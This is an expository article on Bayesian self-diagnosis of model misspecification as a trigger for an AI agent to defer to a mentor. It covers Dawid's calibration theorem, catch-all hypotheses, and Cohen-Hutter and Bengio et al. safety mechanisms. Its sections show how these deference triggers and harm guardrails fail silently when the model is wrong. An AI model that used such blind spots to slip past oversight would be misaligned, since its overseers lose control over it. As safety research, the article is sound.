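# Self-diagnosis of model misspecification as a trigger for deference

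## Hypothesis classes, realizability and deference

In self-diagnosis of model misspecification, an agent uses its own predictions and observations to check whether all the hypotheses it learns with are false. If they appear to be, this can trigger deference, meaning that the agent lets a human or another trusted party choose its action. The subject combines the statistics of learning from wrong models with the design of agents that can ask for help.

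A Bayesian agent starts with a hypothesis class, the set of descriptions of the world among which it spreads its belief. Each hypothesis assigns a probability to every possible observation. The prior is the agent's belief in each hypothesis before it sees any data, and the posterior is its belief afterwards. The agent computes the posterior with Bayes' rule, multiplying its prior belief in each hypothesis by the probability that hypothesis assigned to the data, then dividing by the total over the whole class so that the beliefs sum to 1. To forecast the next observation, the agent averages the hypotheses' predictions, weighted by its current beliefs. This average is the posterior predictive distribution. If the agent also acts, its hypotheses predict observations given its actions, and that part of its beliefs is its world model.

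Realizability is the assumption that the true process is in the hypothesis class. Misspecification means that this assumption is false. Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, remarks that people rarely know that realizability holds, even with very flexible models.

An agent that spreads its belief evenly over a hypothesis class is very uncertain which hypothesis is true, but it is still certain that one of them is. Its beliefs sum to 1 before the data, and Bayes' rule makes them sum to 1 afterwards. If a record of observations is a thousand times less probable under every hypothesis than the agent expected, the factor of a thousand appears in each product of prior and likelihood and in their sum. It therefore cancels, and the posterior is the same as if the fit had been good.

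### The alternating coin

For example, an agent might believe it is watching independent tosses of a coin whose bias, the probability of a 1, is one of 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 0.9. It initially considers these nine values equally likely. The data actually always alternate between 0 and 1. No hypothesis in the class describes this pattern, because under all of them, each toss is independent of the one before.

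After 20 tosses the agent has seen ten 0s and ten 1s. A bias of p gives this record the probability p¹⁰(1−p)¹⁰, which is largest at p = 0.5. The record is 1.5 times as probable under a bias of 0.5 as under 0.4 or 0.6, and after 200 evenly split tosses the factor is 59.

| Tosses seen | Belief in 0.5 | Belief in 0.4 or 0.6 | Belief in the other six |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.67 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.49 | 0.14 |
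| 100 | 0.79 | 0.21 | 0.0003 |
| 200 | 0.97 | 0.03 | under 0.000001 |

By toss 200 the agent has almost no uncertainty left. It gives 0 and 1 equal probability on toss 201, although the pattern makes a 0 certain. The posterior depends only on how many 0s and 1s have appeared, so the agent would have the same beliefs after any other ordering of the same 200 results, including one that a real fair coin might produce. All the evidence against the model is in the order of the tosses, where a suitable test finds it quickly.

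### Where belief settles when every hypothesis is false

Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, worked out what happens in general. Under certain conditions the posterior ends up inside a set that he named the asymptotic carrier. As Shalizi puts the result, this set holds the hypotheses that best approximate the truth in the sense of Kullback-Leibler divergence. For a true distribution q and a hypothesis p the divergence is

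D(q‖p) = Σ q(z) log( q(z) / p(z) ),

with the sum running over all outcomes z. It is the average amount by which the log probability under q exceeds the log probability under p, when q generates the outcomes. It is zero if the two distributions agree and positive otherwise.

Berk's theorem and the more general version that Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006) proved in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* both assume independent draws from one fixed distribution. Alternating tosses are not independent, but two other results cover them. In one of these, *Pathwise Concentration Bounds for Bayesian Beliefs*, Fudenberg, Lanzani and Strack (2021) measure each hypothesis's divergence from the frequencies observed so far. Their theorem holds for every sequence of data. It shows that belief shrinks exponentially in hypotheses whose divergence exceeds the smallest one by more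 than a fixed margin. For the alternating coin, the frequencies are one half each, so the divergence (in natural logarithms) is 0 for a bias of 0.5 and about 0.0204 for 0.4 or 0.6. Over 200 tosses the difference adds up to 4.08, so the ratio of the belief in 0.4 to the belief in 0.5 is e to the power −4.08, or about 0.017.

Shalizi instead measures the divergence per observation from the whole true process, including its dependence. By this measure, a bias of 0.5 diverges from strict alternation by 0.693 per toss, and a bias of 0.4 by 0.714. The difference is again 0.020, and only this difference changes the agent's belief. The 0.693 measures how badly even the best hypothesis fits, but it cancels out of the posterior.

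The posterior does not always converge, either. Berk gave an example of this, and Fudenberg and colleagues give a simple one. Their agent considers only two coin biases, 1/4 and 3/4, and sees the tosses 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. Its belief alternates forever between an even split after an even number of tosses and three-to-one odds on 3/4 after an odd number. This agent is as misspecified as the one with nine hypotheses, but it stays uncertain. So neither certainty nor lasting uncertainty shows whether the truth is in the class.

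### A pessimistic agent that asks a mentor

This matters for deference because many algorithms ask for help when some measure of uncertainty is high. The most developed theoretical proposal of this kind is Cohen and Hutter's *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020). Their agent has a mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. (A policy is a rule for choosing actions given the history so far.) At any step the agent may defer to the mentor, which then picks the action.

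The agent has two hypothesis classes, one of possible environments and one of policies the mentor might be following. It receives rewards between 0 and 1. The value of a policy in an environment is the expected reward from now on, discounted for delay and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.

1. The agent ranks the environments by posterior belief and takes them from the top until their combined belief exceeds a fraction β, which the designer sets.
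2. For every policy it finds the lowest value among the environments in this top set. It selects the policy whose lowest value is highest. That worst-case figure is the pessimistic value, Y.
3. It draws one environment and one mentor policy at random from its posteriors, and computes the value X of that mentor policy in that environment.
4. It draws a positive random number Z, for instance uniformly between 0 and 2. If X is greater than Y + Z, or if Y is 0, it defers. Otherwise it acts on the policy from step 2.

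Suppose that there are three environments and two courses of action.

| Environment | Belief | Value of plan A | Value of plan B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

At β = 0.5, the top set contains only environment 1, and the agent chooses plan A with Y = 0.9. At β = 0.8, the set also includes environment 2, which lowers the worst case for A to 0.2, so the agent switches to plan B with Y = 0.5. At β = 0.95, the set includes all three environments, and Y falls to 0.1. Suppose the agent then draws environment 1 and a mentor policy worth 0.8 there. At β = 0.5, it will not defer. At β = 0.8, it defers if Z is below 0.3, which has a 15% chance, and at β = 0.95 the chance of deferring rises to 35%. In this example, raising β makes the agent more pessimistic, so it acts more cautiously and defers more often.

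Cohen and Hutter prove three guarantees. In the long run, the agent's policy is worth at least as much as the mentor's. The probability that the agent queries the mentor goes to 0. And a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause an event that has not happened before, even if nobody has told it which events are bad. The third guarantee holds because, for any event E within a given bound on complexity, the class contains a copy of the true environment that differs only in that all reward stops forever once E happens. The two make identical predictions until E happens, so no data before then can make the copy less probable relative to the true environment. If β is high enough to keep the copy in the top set, any plan that brings about E at once has a worst-case value of 0, and the agent picks something else or defers. If the copy's prior weight is w, the guarantee holds with probability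 at least 1 − (1 − β)/w. With w = 0.001 and β = 0.9999, this bound is 90%.

All three guarantees assume realizability. Cohen and Hutter assume that the true environment is in the agent's class, and for their performance results they also assume that the mentor's true policy is in the class of mentor policies. The proofs use both assumptions. The results on mentor-level performance and on vanishing queries depend on a lemma that belief in the truth never dwindles to 0, which would fail if the truth had no prior weight. The safety argument needs a copy of the true environment whose posterior weight keeps pace with that of the true environment itself. Cohen and Hutter think the assumption is innocuous because the class can be enormous, for instance every environment that a computer program can approximate in a suitable sense. They acknowledge, though, that nobody can compute the beliefs of an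 agent with such a class. An agent that anyone can build will have a smaller class, which might not contain the truth.

### Why fewer questions do not vouch for the model

Once the agent assigns more than β of its belief to a single environment, the pessimistic value Y is the best value that any policy achieves in that environment. The mentor's policy is one of those policies, so when the agent draws that same environment, X cannot exceed Y and the agent has no reason to ask the mentor. This holds even if the environment is not the true one.

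The alternating coin is an extreme case of this. The agent guesses each toss and earns 1 for a right guess and 0.1 for a wrong one. Its mentor has noticed the pattern and always guesses right. After 200 tosses, the bias of 0.5 holds 0.967 of the belief. This exceeds β, which is set to 0.95, so it is the only hypothesis in the top set. Under that hypothesis, every way of guessing, including the mentor's, is worth 0.55. The mentor can look better only if the agent draws a bias of 0.4 or 0.6, which has probability 0.033, and then by at most 0.09. With Z uniform between 0 and 2, the probability of a query is at most 0.0015, and it keeps falling. The mentor would earn 1 per toss, while an agent that always guesses 1 earns 0.55 on average. The queries die out as they would for an agent with a correct model, but the guarantee of mentor-level performance has failed.

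A falling query rate is therefore evidence that the agent's belief has concentrated, but not that the model is right, because belief concentrates on wrong hypotheses too. If anything, an agent that keeps asking at a steady rate for a very long time gives some reason to suspect misspecification, since queries must die out when both classes contain the truth.

### Bayesian bounds on harm

In a later paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues use a similar worst case to block actions. They want an upper bound on the probability that an action does harm when the true hypothesis is unknown. They imagine a committee whose members hold different theories, all equally compatible with the data. If one member is right, the committee's highest estimate of the probability of harm is at least as high as the true value, so it is safe to go by that estimate.

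The version for data that need not be independent uses a set of credible hypotheses. A hypothesis belongs to the set if its posterior is at least a fraction α of the combined posterior of itself and every hypothesis ranked above it. Let δ be the risk of failure that the designer accepts. If α is smaller than δ times the prior weight of the true hypothesis, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true chance of harm never exceeds the highest estimate from the hypotheses in the set. Bengio and colleagues state that their bounds depend on the true hypothesis having prior weight above 0.

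The coin example shows how the bound can fail without realizability. Each bias has a prior weight of 1/9, so α = 0.01 should give a bound that holds with probability at least 90%. After 200 alternating tosses, the credible set contains the biases 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6. Suppose an action does harm if the next toss is a 0. The highest estimate of the probability of harm in the set is 0.6, so a guardrail that blocks actions above 0.7 allows this one, even though the true probability of harm is 1.

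Bengio and colleagues remark that, for independent data, their convergence result can be adapted to a hypothesis class that does not contain the truth, with the hypotheses closest to the truth taking its place. As in Berk's theorem, belief then concentrates on the closest hypotheses, but these may still be wrong about harm. Their experiment does not test this, because they draw the true reward rule from the set covered by the agent's prior. They list as an open problem how to avoid needing a prior that gives weight to a single complete and correct model.

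### The parts of a trigger

Any trigger for deference needs a statistic, a threshold and a handover. The statistic is a number the agent computes from its data and beliefs, the threshold is the level at which that number triggers deference, and the handover specifies who decides instead and about what. In Cohen and Hutter's agent, the statistic is X − Y, the threshold is the random number Z, and the mentor takes over for a single action. In the experiment of Bengio and colleagues, the statistic is an estimate of harm and the threshold is a fixed probability, but there is no one to take over. The guardrail rejects the action, and if it rejects every action, the episode ends.

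Both statistics come from the posterior, which does not record how badly the best hypothesis fits. A self-check, meaning a test of the agent's model that uses only the agent's own predictions and observations, needs a statistic that keeps this information. For the coin, one such statistic is the number of times the result changes from one toss to the next, which is 199 out of a possible 199. Such a statistic can show that the model is wrong without showing that the mentor would do better, so the handover needs a separate justification.

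## Whether a coherent Bayesian can doubt its own hypothesis class

An agent is coherent if its degrees of belief obey the laws of probability. A coherent agent can easily come to doubt part of its hypothesis class. Suppose the agent watching the alternating coin had a tenth hypothesis, that the tosses strictly alternate starting with 0, and gave it a prior of only 0.001. After 20 tosses its belief in that hypothesis would be above 0.999. It could abandon the idea of independent tosses because a better hypothesis was already in the class. A self-check is meant for the case where the class has no better hypothesis to offer, and there is an argument that a coherent agent must rule out the failure such a check looks for:

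1. The hypothesis class and the prior together fix a probability for everything the agent might ever observe, including events that depend on the whole endless sequence. Call this overall distribution Π.
2. Π gives probability 1 to the event that the agent's forecasts will be well calibrated in the long run, meaning that its stated probabilities will agree with the observed frequencies.
3. Lasting miscalibration, the failure that a self-check looks for, therefore has probability 0.
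4. Bayes' rule never raises a probability of 0, whatever finite record the agent sees.

If this is right, updating alone cannot lead the agent to believe that its forecasts are permanently off, however bad its past forecasts were.

### Dawid's calibration theorem

Dawid (1982) proved the claim about calibration in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*. Each day, his forecaster knows everything that has happened so far and gives a probability for an event on the next day, such as rain. Let Yᵢ be 1 if the event of day i happens and 0 otherwise. The forecast Fᵢ is the probability of that event under Π, given what the forecaster knew on day i − 1.

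We test the forecasts on a set of days, chosen by any rule that uses only information from before a day to decide whether to include it. (Without this restriction, we could pick only the dry days and discredit any forecaster.) Among the chosen days up to day k, let pₖ be the proportion on which the event happened and fₖ the average forecast. Dawid's theorem is that, with probability 1 under Π, pₖ − fₖ goes to 0 if the number of chosen days grows without limit.

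The proof uses the forecast errors Yᵢ − Fᵢ. Under Π each error has an expected value of 0 given the past, because Fᵢ is by definition the expected value of Yᵢ. Dividing the error on the nth chosen day by n and adding up the results gives a running total that is a martingale, a process whose expected next value always equals its current value. Each error has a variance of at most 1/4, and the series 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + ... adds up to about 1.64, so the expected square of the total never exceeds about 0.41. A martingale whose expected square is bounded in this way converges to a finite limit with probability 1. Kronecker's lemma then implies that the plain average of the errors, which is pₖ − fₖ, goes to 0.

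This proof uses only the forecaster's own probabilities, not the actual weather. Dawid gives a special case in which the forecaster names the median of its distribution for the next day's maximum temperature. The forecaster gives probability 1/2 to a higher temperature, whatever has happened before, so under Π the days above and below the median behave like tosses of a fair coin. Suppose that 80 of the first 100 temperatures exceed their medians. The forecaster had given 80 or more a chance of less than one in a billion, but it has to treat the record as a coincidence and still give probability 1/2 to exceeding the next median.

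The choice of test days determines which faults appear. Dawid considers a forecaster that believes a coin's tosses are independent, with an unknown bias. Over all tosses, its forecasts will look well calibrated as long as the frequency of 1s converges, even if the tosses are not independent. Looking only at tosses that follow a 1 can expose the dependence. The first 200 tosses of the alternating coin include 99 that follow a 1. The agent with nine biases forecasts a 1 with probability 0.5 on each of them, and all 99 are 0s. The agent can measure the gap between its forecasts and the outcomes, but given its beliefs, it must expect the gap to close.

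### Worlds in which the forecasts fail

Dawid saw that the conflict would disappear for a distribution that could not be miscalibrated, though he doubted that one existed. Oakes (1985), in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist*, proved that none does. For any forecasting system, the true probability of rain could depend on the forecast x, equalling x + 0.5 when x is at most 0.5 and 1 − x when x is above 0.5. The forecast would then never match the true probability. For example, a forecast of 0.3 makes the true probability 0.8, and a forecast of 0.9 makes it 0.1. If the system forecasts 0.3 on infinitely many days, it will rain on 80% of them in the long run.

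In a simpler version, it snows exactly when the forecast probability of snow is below 0.5. With the agent that has nine biases, this rule produces the alternating coin. The agent's first forecast is 0.5, so the outcome is 0 (no snow). That pulls the next forecast below 0.5, so the outcome is 1 (snow), which brings the forecast back to 0.5, and the cycle repeats. A coin that alternates without reacting to the agent has the same effect.

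Belot's *Failure of Calibration Is Typical* (2013) examines how common such sequences are. Belot uses a weak standard he calls high-low calibration. It requires the average gap between forecasts and outcomes to go to 0 both on days with forecasts of at least 0.5 and on days with lower forecasts. He proves that every forecasting system fails this standard on typical sequences.

"Typical" is a topological term here. A set of sequences is nowhere dense if every finite string of 0s and 1s can be extended to a string that begins no sequence in the set. A set is meagre if it is a union of countably many nowhere dense sets, and a property is typical if the sequences that lack it form a meagre set. Belot's proof uses a game in which two players take turns adding finite strings to a growing sequence. On each of her turns, the second player makes it snow exactly when the forecast is below 0.5, and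 continues until the average gap on one of the two kinds of day is at least 0.25. She can do this whatever the first player adds, so the average gaps do not both converge to zero. By a known theorem, a set is meagre exactly when the second player has a strategy for keeping the sequence out of it. The sequences on which the system is calibrated therefore form a meagre set.

Belot's theorem does not show that failure is probable, or estimate how often agents will fail in real environments. *Obligation, Permission, and Bayesian Orgulity* (Nielsen and Stewart, 2019) notes that the sequences in which the frequency of 1s tends to 1/2 are also meagre, yet a fair coin produces one of them with probability 1. The theorem does imply that a good record never rules out failure, because every finite record has some continuation on which calibration fails.

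### Belot's charge and the replies to it

In *Bayesian Orgulity* (2013), Belot turned such results into an objection to Bayesianism as a theory of rationality. He considers an agent that sees an endless sequence of 0s and 1s bit by bit and has to judge whether it is periodic. No finite record settles the question. He calls an agent open-minded if further data could always move its belief to either side of 1/2. Some sequences would push such an agent's belief back and forth across 1/2 forever. These sequences are typical, but the agent gives them a total probability of 0.

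Belot grants that non-Bayesian methods also fail on typical sequences, but he objects that a Bayesian has to be certain of success. Someone might choose a prior as the best available and still think it might mislead them in the long run, which is incoherent by Bayesian standards. Switching to another prior does not help, because the new prior can also fail and assigns probability 0 to its own failure. Forbidding open-minded priors would not help either, since every prior assigns probability 1 to being calibrated and yet fails to be calibrated on typical sequences.

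Much of the later debate has been about which premise Belot's argument requires. In *Standards for Modest Bayesian Credences*, Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish and colleagues (2018) take him to hold that a rational agent must never give probability 1 to a meagre set, and they argue that this rule has unacceptable consequences. Nielsen and Stewart agree that the rule is implausible, since it would forbid anyone to be sure that a coin is fair. But they think the argument requires only the weaker premise that doubt about one's own convergence is sometimes permissible, so showing that such doubt is not compulsory does not answer the objection. The weaker premise is also the relevant one for a self-check, because the agent has to be able to doubt its model but does not have to doubt it always.

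Elga (2015), in *Bayesian humility*, accepts that the doubt is permissible and allows for it by dropping countable additivity, the rule that the probability that one of countably many mutually exclusive events happens is the sum of their probabilities. There are independent reasons to question this rule. The probabilist Bruno de Finetti thought one should be free to regard a lottery with a ticket for every whole number as fair. Each ticket would then have probability 0, although some ticket is sure to win. An agent whose beliefs are only finitely additive can assign a positive probability to its own failure to converge.

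Nielsen and Stewart show that every ordinary prior has a finitely additive counterpart that agrees with it about all events involving finitely many observations, but gives probability 1 to every typical property. Together with Belot's theorem, this means that the counterpart gives probability 1 to its own miscalibration in the long run. Yet its forecasts after any finite record are the same as the ordinary prior's. After 200 tosses of the alternating coin, it too gives probability 0.5 to a 1 on toss 201. This doubt concerns only the infinite future, so it doesn't help with a self-check, which has to work with finite data.

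For finite data, a version of Dawid's result holds without countable additivity. Over n test days, the expected square of the gap between frequency and average forecast is at most 1/(4n) under Π. Over 10,000 days, the agent therefore gives at most a 1% chance to a gap above 0.05. Dawid did not think giving up countable additivity would change his general conclusion. So Elga's reply answers Belot's charge of arrogance but does not give an agent a usable way to detect a bad model.

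Weatherson (2015), in *For Bayesians, Rational Modesty Requires Imprecision*, describes the agent with a set of probability functions instead of a single one, and the agent updates each by Bayes' rule. The set succeeds on the question of periodicity only if there is a time after which every function in it stays on the correct side of 1/2. Each function still assigns probability 1 to its own success, but Weatherson constructs a set in which every function assigns probability 1/2 to the failure of the set as a whole.

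Weatherson concedes that this modesty is fragile. If the data begin with a pattern that occurs twice and starts a third time, as in the first five tosses of the alternating coin (0, 1, 0, 1, 0), the functions all come to agree and the certainty of success returns. He claims only that his set shows open-mindedness and modesty to be compatible, not that it describes a rational agent.

Roush's *Bayesian Re-Calibration* (2017) considers a more everyday kind of self-doubt. A pilot is 99% sure she has enough fuel for fifty extra miles. She then sees that she is flying at 10,500 feet, where low oxygen can impair her judgment without her noticing. Roush represents reliability by a calibration curve, which gives the objective probability y that a claim is true when the person believes it to degree x. Someone who learns y should adopt it as their new degree of belief. If they are unsure of the curve,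 they should average over the possibilities. Suppose the pilot thinks there is a 50% chance that her judgment is sound, and that otherwise the objective probability could be anything from 0 to 1, with an average of 0.5. Her new confidence is 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.745.

This revision is coherent because the pilot was never certain of her own reliability. An artificial agent could make it too, if it has hypotheses about its own reliability and evidence that bears on them. But those hypotheses enlarge its hypothesis class, and Dawid's theorem applies again to the enlarged agent's corrected forecasts. A vague suspicion would not help the coin agent, because averaging its forecast of 0.5 with another 0.5 changes nothing. To improve, it would have to suspect that 1s are rarer after a 1, which is the kind of hypothesis it was missing.

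### Criticism from outside the model

Dawid's own answer was that a forecaster should treat its probabilities as tentatively as the output of someone else's forecasting system. People who use a statistical program for medical diagnosis change or discard it if its predictions clash with the facts. Dawid thought that a forecaster should likewise choose in advance some event to which its distribution gives almost no probability, such as a long run of poor calibration, and suspect the distribution if that event happens. He acknowledged that this is incoherent. If rain followed only 20% of a forecaster's 30% forecasts, and the forecaster therefore replaces 30% with 20%, it is giving two probabilities to one event on the same information, because the original 30% already took that record into account.

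Joseph Kadane, in a comment published with Dawid's article, saw no reason to take this step, because no finite record determines what happens in the limit and a forecaster with a full distribution has already decided how to respond to every possible record. But he doubted that any person could write down such a distribution, since doing so would require anticipating every future discovery. A program has a full distribution, but usually because its designer chose a class that was convenient to compute with. The designer did not anticipate every discovery either, so the fact that the program's response was fixed in advance is a poor reason to trust it.

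The statistician George Box had clarified the practice in 1980 by separating estimation, which finds the posterior and takes the model for granted, from criticism, which assesses how probable the data were under the model as a whole. That probability cancels out of the posterior.

In *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, Gelman and Shalizi (2011) build on Box and describe a principal-agent problem in which the scientist is the principal and the Bayesian model is the agent, like an owner who has to rely on a manager. Unlike the agent, the scientist is not certain that the hypothesis class contains the truth. They think adding a catch-all hypothesis would not be a small correction, so the scientist has to check the model by means other than updating. They treat a check as an attempt to refute the model, in which the scientist works out what data the fitted model would typically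 produce and compares them with the real data.

Noticing that a model is wrong does not require an alternative model. Gelman and Shalizi point to Newtonian physics, which had visible problems before relativity and quantum mechanics existed. They also describe their own work on voting in the United States. Their first model let states differ in how Republican they were, but assumed that income affected votes equally in every state. Graphs of the survey data against the fitted curves showed that this assumption was wrong. When they let the effect of income vary by state, they found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. They never computed the probability that any of the models was true.

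The drawback is that the check needs a standard that the agent's own probabilities do not supply. If the agent rejected a model whenever the data were improbable, it would reject a bias of 0.5 whatever it saw, because every possible sequence of 200 tosses has the same probability under that bias, about 6 × 10⁻⁶¹. Someone has to choose what to count, such as the number of changes between neighbouring tosses. The agent's probabilities then determine how unusual 199 changes would be, but not how unusual a result must be to raise an alarm, or what to do next. Dawid could find no clear logical principles for settling such details, and he warned that nothing guarantees better forecasts from the repaired model. Gelman and Shalizi leave these decisions to the statistician. If an agent has to check itself, the designer must make them beforehand. An alarm then means that the data passed a threshold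 the designer set, not that the agent has inferred that its hypothesis class is wrong.

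## Reserving probability for hypotheses not yet written down

An agent can leave room for doubt about its hypothesis class by reserving some probability for the possibility that every hypothesis stated so far is false. The philosopher Abner Shimony suggested this for scientific inference in 1970 and called that possibility the catch-all hypothesis. Including it lets the agent doubt all its named hypotheses at once without breaking the laws of probability.

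This suggests a simple trigger for deference, in which the agent hands over the decision once its belief in the catch-all passes a threshold, say 0.5. Updating by Bayes' rule would set off the trigger, so the designer would not have to pick a separate test, and the agent would not have to follow Dawid's recommendation to step outside its own probabilities.

### The missing likelihood

The difficulty is that Bayes' rule needs the probability of the data under each hypothesis, which is called the likelihood. If H₁ to Hₙ are the named hypotheses, H_c is the catch-all and E is the data, then

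P(H_c | E) = P(H_c) P(E | H_c) / [P(H₁) P(E | H₁) + ... + P(Hₙ) P(E | Hₙ) + P(H_c) P(E | H_c)].

Every named hypothesis has its own likelihood. A bias of 0.5, for example, gives any particular record of 20 tosses a probability of about one in a million. "Something else" has no single likelihood because it includes both strict alternation, which gives the alternating record a probability of 1, and a coin that always lands on 1, which gives that record a probability of 0. Averaging over all such possibilities would require a weight for every unstated hypothesis.

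A designer could fill the gap by inventing a likelihood for the catch-all hypothesis. Suppose the agent watching the alternating coin gives the catch-all a prior of 0.01 and each of the nine biases 0.11. The designer stipulates that the tosses are fair and independent under the catch-all. This is a natural choice for someone who has no idea what else might be going on, because it makes all sequences of a given length equally probable.

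| Tosses seen | Belief in the catch-all |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.010 |
| 20 | 0.033 |
| 100 | 0.067 |
| 200 | 0.081 |
| Limit | 0.083 |

The catch-all now makes the same predictions as a bias of 0.5, so the ratio of their probabilities stays at 0.01 to 0.11 whatever the tosses. As the other eight biases lose probability, the catch-all's probability rises towards a limit of 0.01/0.12, or about 0.083. A threshold of 0.1 would therefore never trigger deference. A threshold of 0.05 would trigger it at toss 52, but it would also do so for a fair coin that had landed heads and tails equally often by then, because none of these likelihoods depends on the order of the tosses.

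A different choice of probabilities for the catch-all would catch this fault and miss others. Suppose that under the catch-all, each toss differs from the one before with probability 0.9. After 20 tosses of the alternating coin, the agent's belief in the catch-all would be 0.9996. If the coin kept repeating 0, 0, 1, 1 instead, that belief would fall below one in a million after 20 tosses, although the class would be just as wrong. The probabilities of all sequences of a given length must add up to 1, so a catch-all that gives some sequences more probability has to give others less. Such a catch-all is really a tenth hypothesis about the coin, and tests that bet on a stated alternative use this kind of hypothesis openly.

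A catch-all that keeps its share of belief can also make an agent defer too much. Cohen and Hutter's agent asks its mentor whenever every plan has a worst case of 0. With the first invented likelihood, a bias of 0.5 has 0.889 of the belief after 200 tosses and the catch-all has 0.081, so the agent's top set must include both to reach β = 0.95. If the designer assumes that any reward is possible under the catch-all, every plan has a worst case of 0 and the agent defers at every step, even if the coin is fair.

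### Carving new hypotheses out of the catch-all

In the open-minded Bayesianism that Wenmackers and Romeijn (2015) propose in *New theory about old evidence*, a hypothesis is a set of probability assignments to the possible data, and the catch-all is the set of all assignments that no stated hypothesis covers. For the coin, the catch-all includes a bias of 0.55, strict alternation, and every other kind of dependence between tosses. Its prior and likelihood appear in the formulas as symbols without values. The agent therefore cannot compute the posterior of any hypothesis, but it can compute the ratio between the posteriors of two stated hypotheses, because the unknown terms cancel.

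When someone states a new hypothesis, the agent takes that hypothesis's prior out of the catch-all's share and keeps the ratios among the old hypotheses the same. If the new hypothesis's share of the enlarged class is p, the agent multiplies each old hypothesis's share by 1 − p. It then applies Bayes' rule to the data it already has.

Wenmackers and Romeijn illustrate this with a food inspector who tests five dishes in a restaurant for salmonella. She thinks each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the required precautions and a 20% chance if it does not. All five tests come back positive. This has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰ under the first hypothesis and 0.00032 under the second, so if she started with even odds, she should now be almost certain that the kitchen is at fault. She then realizes that the test strips may be contaminated, in which case every test would be positive.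 If all three hypotheses get equal priors, contaminated strips are now 3,125 times as probable as a careless kitchen.

An agent could use this rule after a handover to absorb a hypothesis that its mentor supplies, but the rule is less helpful for deciding when to hand over. Even if the catch-all had a definite prior of 0.01, its likelihood could be anything from 0 to 1. After any evenly split record of 20 tosses, the agent's belief in the catch-all could then be anything from 0 to 0.99997, so no threshold on that belief would separate good models from bad ones.

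Wenmackers and Romeijn deliberately leave the decision to introduce a new theory outside their model. They remark that it typically follows evidence that was very improbable under every current hypothesis, when more probable evidence had seemed possible. The inspector's five positive results fit this description, but so do 200 tosses of a coin that is in fact fair. Any record of those tosses is extremely improbable, and 200 1s in a row would have been far more probable under a bias of 0.9. An agent that followed the remark literally would therefore doubt a correct model.

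They also accept that their framework only tells an agent what to believe when the agent supposes, for the moment, that the truth is among the stated hypotheses. An agent deciding whether to defer needs to know whether to make that supposition.

### Late arrivals and convergence to the truth

If a Bayesian agent's hypothesis class contains the true hypothesis from the start, its forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability 1. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, prove that convergence can fail when new hypotheses keep being added without end, even in a version where the catch-all hypothesis has a definite prior that limits how much probability the new ones can receive. Convergence still holds if only finitely many are added, because after the last one the agent is an ordinary Bayesian again.

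Suppose a coin is fair. The agent gives this hypothesis a prior of 0.99 and reserves 0.01 for hypotheses proposed later. After ten tosses, someone proposes that those exact ten results were bound to happen, and that the next toss will be a 1 with probability 0.9. The agent gives this new hypothesis a prior of 0.005. The probability of the ten results under the fair-coin hypothesis was only 1/1,024, so the new hypothesis has a posterior of about 0.84. The agent's forecast of a 1 rises from 0.5 to more than 0.8.

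The next such hypothesis may get only half as much prior, but adding it slightly later makes up for this, since all the older hypotheses lose probability with each toss they fail to predict with certainty. An endless series of these hypotheses can keep pulling the forecasts away from 0.5, even though their priors never add up to more than 0.01 and the truth was in the class from the start. The danger here is that new hypotheses gain too much belief by fitting old data, whereas the philosopher John Earman had worried that hypotheses split off from a catch-all would eventually have too little prior to become credible.

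Sterkenburg and de Heide fix this by scoring a new hypothesis on earlier data as if it had given those data the same probability the agent did at the time. Its posterior therefore starts equal to its prior and can rise only through its predictions of new data. In the example, the new hypothesis starts with a probability of about 0.005, and the forecast probability of a 1 rises only to 0.502. Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that, with this rule and a limited reserve of prior probability, the agent's forecasts of the next outcome converge to the true probabilities with probability 1 once someone has stated the true hypothesis. They leave open whether the same holds for forecasts about the whole future.

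The repair also makes the agent slower to accept true hypotheses. Suppose that after 200 alternating tosses, a mentor suggests strict alternation and the agent gives it a prior share of 0.001. Under Wenmackers and Romeijn's rule, the agent counts the earlier tosses as evidence and becomes practically certain of alternation at once. Under the repaired rule, those tosses don't count. The odds on alternation roughly double with each further toss, so its probability takes about ten tosses to reach one half and about twenty to reach 0.999. That delay could be serious for an agent whose next ten decisions matter.

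The guarantee applies only after the true hypothesis has entered the class, so it doesn't protect an agent if nobody ever states that hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide also do not say when an agent should accept new hypotheses. They think this might be determined by a formal check for misfit between the data and the current model, which would provide the trigger that the catch-all does not.

### When the catch-all is as probable as the best theory

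The philosopher Kyle Stanford argues that scientists have repeatedly overlooked theories that were at least as plausible, given the evidence they had, as the ones they accepted. He infers that today's best theories in fundamental areas of science probably have such unconceived alternatives too. Ruhmkorff, in *Unconceived alternatives and the cathedral problem* (2015), works out what this would mean for a Bayesian who learns by eliminating rival theories.

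If at least one unconceived theory is about as plausible as the best stated one, the catch-all should be at least about as probable as that stated theory. Suppose each has probability 0.3 and stated rivals share the remaining 0.4. If evidence then eliminates every rival without counting against the catch-all, the best theory and the catch-all each rise to 0.5. In general, such evidence can raise the probability of a stated hypothesis H to at most P(H) / (P(H) + P(H_c)), where H_c is the catch-all. This limit is one half when the two start out equal.

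The calculation assumes that nothing counts against the catch-all, and Ruhmkorff explains why evidence against it is hard to find. A specific theory about the motions of the Earth and Sun can predict stellar parallax, a shift in the apparent positions of stars as the Earth moves. The denial of that theory includes some arrangements that produce parallax and some that don't, so neither seeing parallax nor failing to see it tests the denial as a whole.

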